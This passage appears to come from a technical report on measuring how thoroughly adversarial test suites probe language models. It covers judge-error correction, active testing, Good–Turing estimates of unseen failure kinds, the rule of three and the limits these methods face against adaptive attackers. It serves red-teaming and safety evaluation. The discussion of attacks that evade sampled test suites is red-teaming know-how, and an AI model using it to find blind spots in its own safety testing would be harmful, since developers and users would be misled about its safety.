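The trial should count distinct kinds of failure, and whoever groups the failures should not know which method found them. Suite size also affects this count, because a larger collection of failures usually forms more clusters even if it is no more varied. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and concluded that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways. That may be true, but having more failures to cluster could also produce the correlation. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method, as Sorokin and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but a tester with a fixed budget also needs to know how many kinds each method found in total.

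Judge errors can favour one method if its prompts draw responses that the judge handles badly. The earlier formula for the measured failure rate can be turned round to give

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate),

where the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the measured rates were 46% and 60%. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) for the second, which are both 50%.

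To use the formula, people must label a random sample of responses from each suite, including responses that the judge passed. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. Suppose the judge flags 3% of responses and catches 90% of failures. The formula then gives a true failure rate of 1.1% if the false alarm rate is 2%, but zero if it is 3%. A sample of a few hundred labels can't reliably distinguish 2% from 3%.

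No such formula corrects a count of kinds. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 harmless responses adds about ten false failures, each of which may look like a new kind. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated judges alone may not be enough to decide whether a failure contradicts a developer's safety claim. Wei and colleagues, whose framework has six threat categories, have experts audit a sample of the reported failures and check whether each one can be triggered again. A tester with little time for reading should start with the kinds that appeared only once.

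### Why the suite's failure rate is not the rate in use

A suite chosen for diversity deliberately has an unusual mix of prompts. Suppose a pool contains 900 everyday prompts, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and 100 strange ones, on which it fails 30% of the time. The pool's failure rate is 3.9%. A diverse suite with 50 of each would have a failure rate of 15.5%. If users send strange prompts only once in 1,000 requests, the failure rate in use is about 1.0%.

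If the tester chose the prompts within each group at random, they can recover the rate in use by weighting each group's result by its share of real traffic. Farthest-point selection doesn't allow this correction, because once the first prompt is fixed, most prompts in the pool have no chance of selection, and weights can't make up for prompts that can't be chosen.

Active testing concentrates on informative examples but draws them at random with known probabilities. A cheap substitute model, called a surrogate, predicts how badly the target model will do on each example, and a program draws examples with a high predicted loss more often. (The loss measures how wrong an answer is. In adversarial testing it could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.) A plain average would give these examples too much influence, so Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large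 Language Models*, use a weighted one:

estimate = (1/M) × sum over draws m of v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 ).

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of examples drawn, and q_m is the probability that the program assigned to the mth example just before drawing it. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, a first example drawn with the ordinary probability of 0.001 has a weight of 1. Its weight would be 0.28 if it were five times as likely to be drawn, and 4.6 if it were a fifth as likely.

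Berrada and colleagues tried this on two sizes of Llama 2 with four text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and with up to 400 labels. The squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling, taking the median over tasks, models and budgets. Under random sampling, squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match this result. The surrogate learned from a few examples in its prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a target ten times its size.

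The method failed in one case, when the larger model was both surrogate and target on the film reviews. The dataset contained wrong labels, and active testing selects examples where the model seems to be wrong. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label, and removing the suspicious examples fixed the problem.

They didn't test attacks, where an unreliable judge could cause the same problem. Rare failures to which the surrogate assigns a low probability are also a concern, because one failure with a weight of 4.6 in a sample of 100 raises the estimated failure rate by 4.6 percentage points. Giving every prompt a reasonable minimum probability of being sampled limits such jumps but makes sampling somewhat less efficient.

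### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

A failure rate doesn't tell a tester whether further tests would reveal anything new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate of this while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next test shows a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

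If 1,000 tests have revealed 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The numerator excludes kinds that appeared more than once, but the denominator includes every test, even those that passed.

This works because any of the 1,000 tests could equally well have come last. The last test reveals a new kind only if no other test showed that kind. This is true of 12 of the tests, so a randomly chosen last test would have revealed a new kind 1.2% of the time. The reasoning holds only if the order of the tests doesn't matter, as when they are independent draws from one source. Even then the estimate is rough, since another 1,000 tests could easily produce 8 or 17 kinds that appear only once.

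In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs. He compares a tester to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. In his main example, the "species" are paths through an image-processing library, and the fuzzer is the widely used AFL.

After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 0.0007%. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate was about a ninth as large. At that rate, a new path would appear about every 15 minutes. If every crash involves a new path, a first crash can't be more likely than a new path, so the estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that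 the next input causes a first crash.

Böhme also estimates the total number of paths, using the formula

total = kinds seen + ((n − 1)/n) × (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice),

where n is the number of tests. At 12 hours, with 4,944 paths seen and 70 of them seen twice, the total comes to about 6,371, which suggests that AFL had found 78% of them. But after a week AFL had found only 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high.

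The Good–Turing formula can go wrong when a single test reveals many kinds of failure at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters code that no earlier run has reached. The number of code elements seen in only one run jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Counting the runs that contain at least one such element gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real software, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its original size, and a tester who relied on the original formula would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used the correction. A long conversation with a language model can also contain several new kinds of failure, so the tester should count the conversations that contain at least one kind seen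 in no other conversation, rather than the kinds themselves.

Researchers have mostly applied these estimates to language models for purposes other than measuring test coverage. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but has not yet expressed, such as theorems it hasn't named. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the share of facts that appear only once in training data to help explain why models make false statements. Neither paper estimates how many kinds of safety failure a test suite has missed, although the formula would be easy to apply to that problem.

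Any such application would depend on how the tester defines a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies related estimates to data from wearable sensors and hospital records. Subdividing the activity categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity increased both the number of observed states, from 14 to 78, and the estimated share of situations with too little data. Conversely, if the 12 kinds seen once in the earlier example belong to three broader kinds with four failures each, merging them reduces the estimate from 1.2% to zero.

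### No failures in 300 tests

When a suite finds no failures at all, Good–Turing gives an estimate of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 passes the bound is about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes.

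The 1% bound from 300 tests without a failure applies to the average failure rate over the source of the prompts. It is consistent with one prompt in 200 failing every time, and a random suite of 300 would miss all such prompts 22% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent tests. If each prompt always gives the same result, running 60 prompts five times each amounts to 60 tests, and the bound rises to about 5%. A judge that catches only 75% of failures raises the 1% bound to about 1.3%.

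Jones and colleagues use 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later prompts, extrapolating from the highest failure probabilities in the test sample. Their better method came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

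### When tests are chosen adaptively or attackers differ

Farthest-point selection avoids prompts that resemble earlier ones, so it may find each kind of failure only once. The Good–Turing estimate will then overstate how much remains to be found. Mode collapse in the generator causes the opposite error. The generator repeats a few attacks, so hardly any kinds of failure appear just once and the estimate falls towards zero. A tester could wrongly conclude that the search is complete, when the generator has only stopped producing new attacks.

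Fuzzers that build on their most interesting inputs also violate the assumption. Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. A tester who trusts the estimate may stop a campaign that, given the real risk, should run orders of magnitude longer. In Böhme's earlier example, a forecast made after ten minutes predicted 71.7% statement coverage five minutes later, but AFL reached 83.3%.

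Near-duplicate tests can bias the estimate even without adaptive search. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) proves that when the source repeats each item several times in a row, the Good–Turing estimate remains biased however long the sample is. Suppose a suite has 200 attacks in five wordings each, and 40 of the attacks each expose a different kind of failure in all five wordings. Each kind then appears five times in the 1,000 tests, so none appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. Counting each attack as one test gives an estimate of 40 out of 200, or 20%.

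The rule of three fails in similar ways. If a developer trains the model on its failures and reruns the same 300 prompts, 300 passes show only that the repair worked on those prompts. The 1% bound requires a new random sample. A suite of 300 prompts chosen by distance doesn't support the bound either, because those prompts weren't sampled at random.

Attackers cause a different problem, which better sampling from the pool can't solve. Suppose one attack always works but would turn up only once in 100,000 random draws. A suite of 300 will almost certainly miss it, and the pool's true failure rate may be below 1%, but someone who knows the attack can use it every time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the Good–Turing guarantee to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

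A tester can still use both estimates by setting aside part of the budget for random draws from the pool. The estimates are valid for the pool if the tester fixes the number of draws in advance and keeps them separate from the coverage-selected prompts. The tester can use those prompts to look for unusual failures. A sensible stopping rule might require a set number of random tests with no new kind of failure and a review of the largest uncovered groups. Neither condition guarantees protection against an attacker who searches outside the pool.

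### What a coverage report should state

A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the choices that produced it. The invented entries below illustrate the level of detail someone else would need to repeat the measurement.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 12,000 prompts from three public collections and one generator, after removal of duplicates |
| Embedding | Model name and version, cosine distance, limit of 8,192 tokens, no prompts cut |
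| Threshold | 0.4, chosen before selection by reading 200 pairs; coverage also given at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Budget | 500 prompts by farthest-point selection and 300 at random, five responses each |
| Judge | Model and instructions; catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, based on 600 human labels |
| Coverage | 71% of the pool, compared with 58% for random suites of 500 |
| Uncovered regions | 3,480 prompts, including 410 in Vietnamese and 260 long role-playing scenarios |

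The budget entry should also give the stopping rule and say whether the attacker could adapt to earlier responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate to repeated attacks without knowing the attack generator, the judge, the stopping rule, the number of attempts and how the attempts depend on one another. For example, if every attempt on a given request has the same outcome, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

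The uncovered regions take the most work to describe, because someone has to read prompts from each group and identify what they have in common. But a company about to launch its product in Vietnam can act on knowing that 410 Vietnamese prompts have no tested neighbour. It would have no reason to delay the launch if it knew only that the coverage score was 71%.
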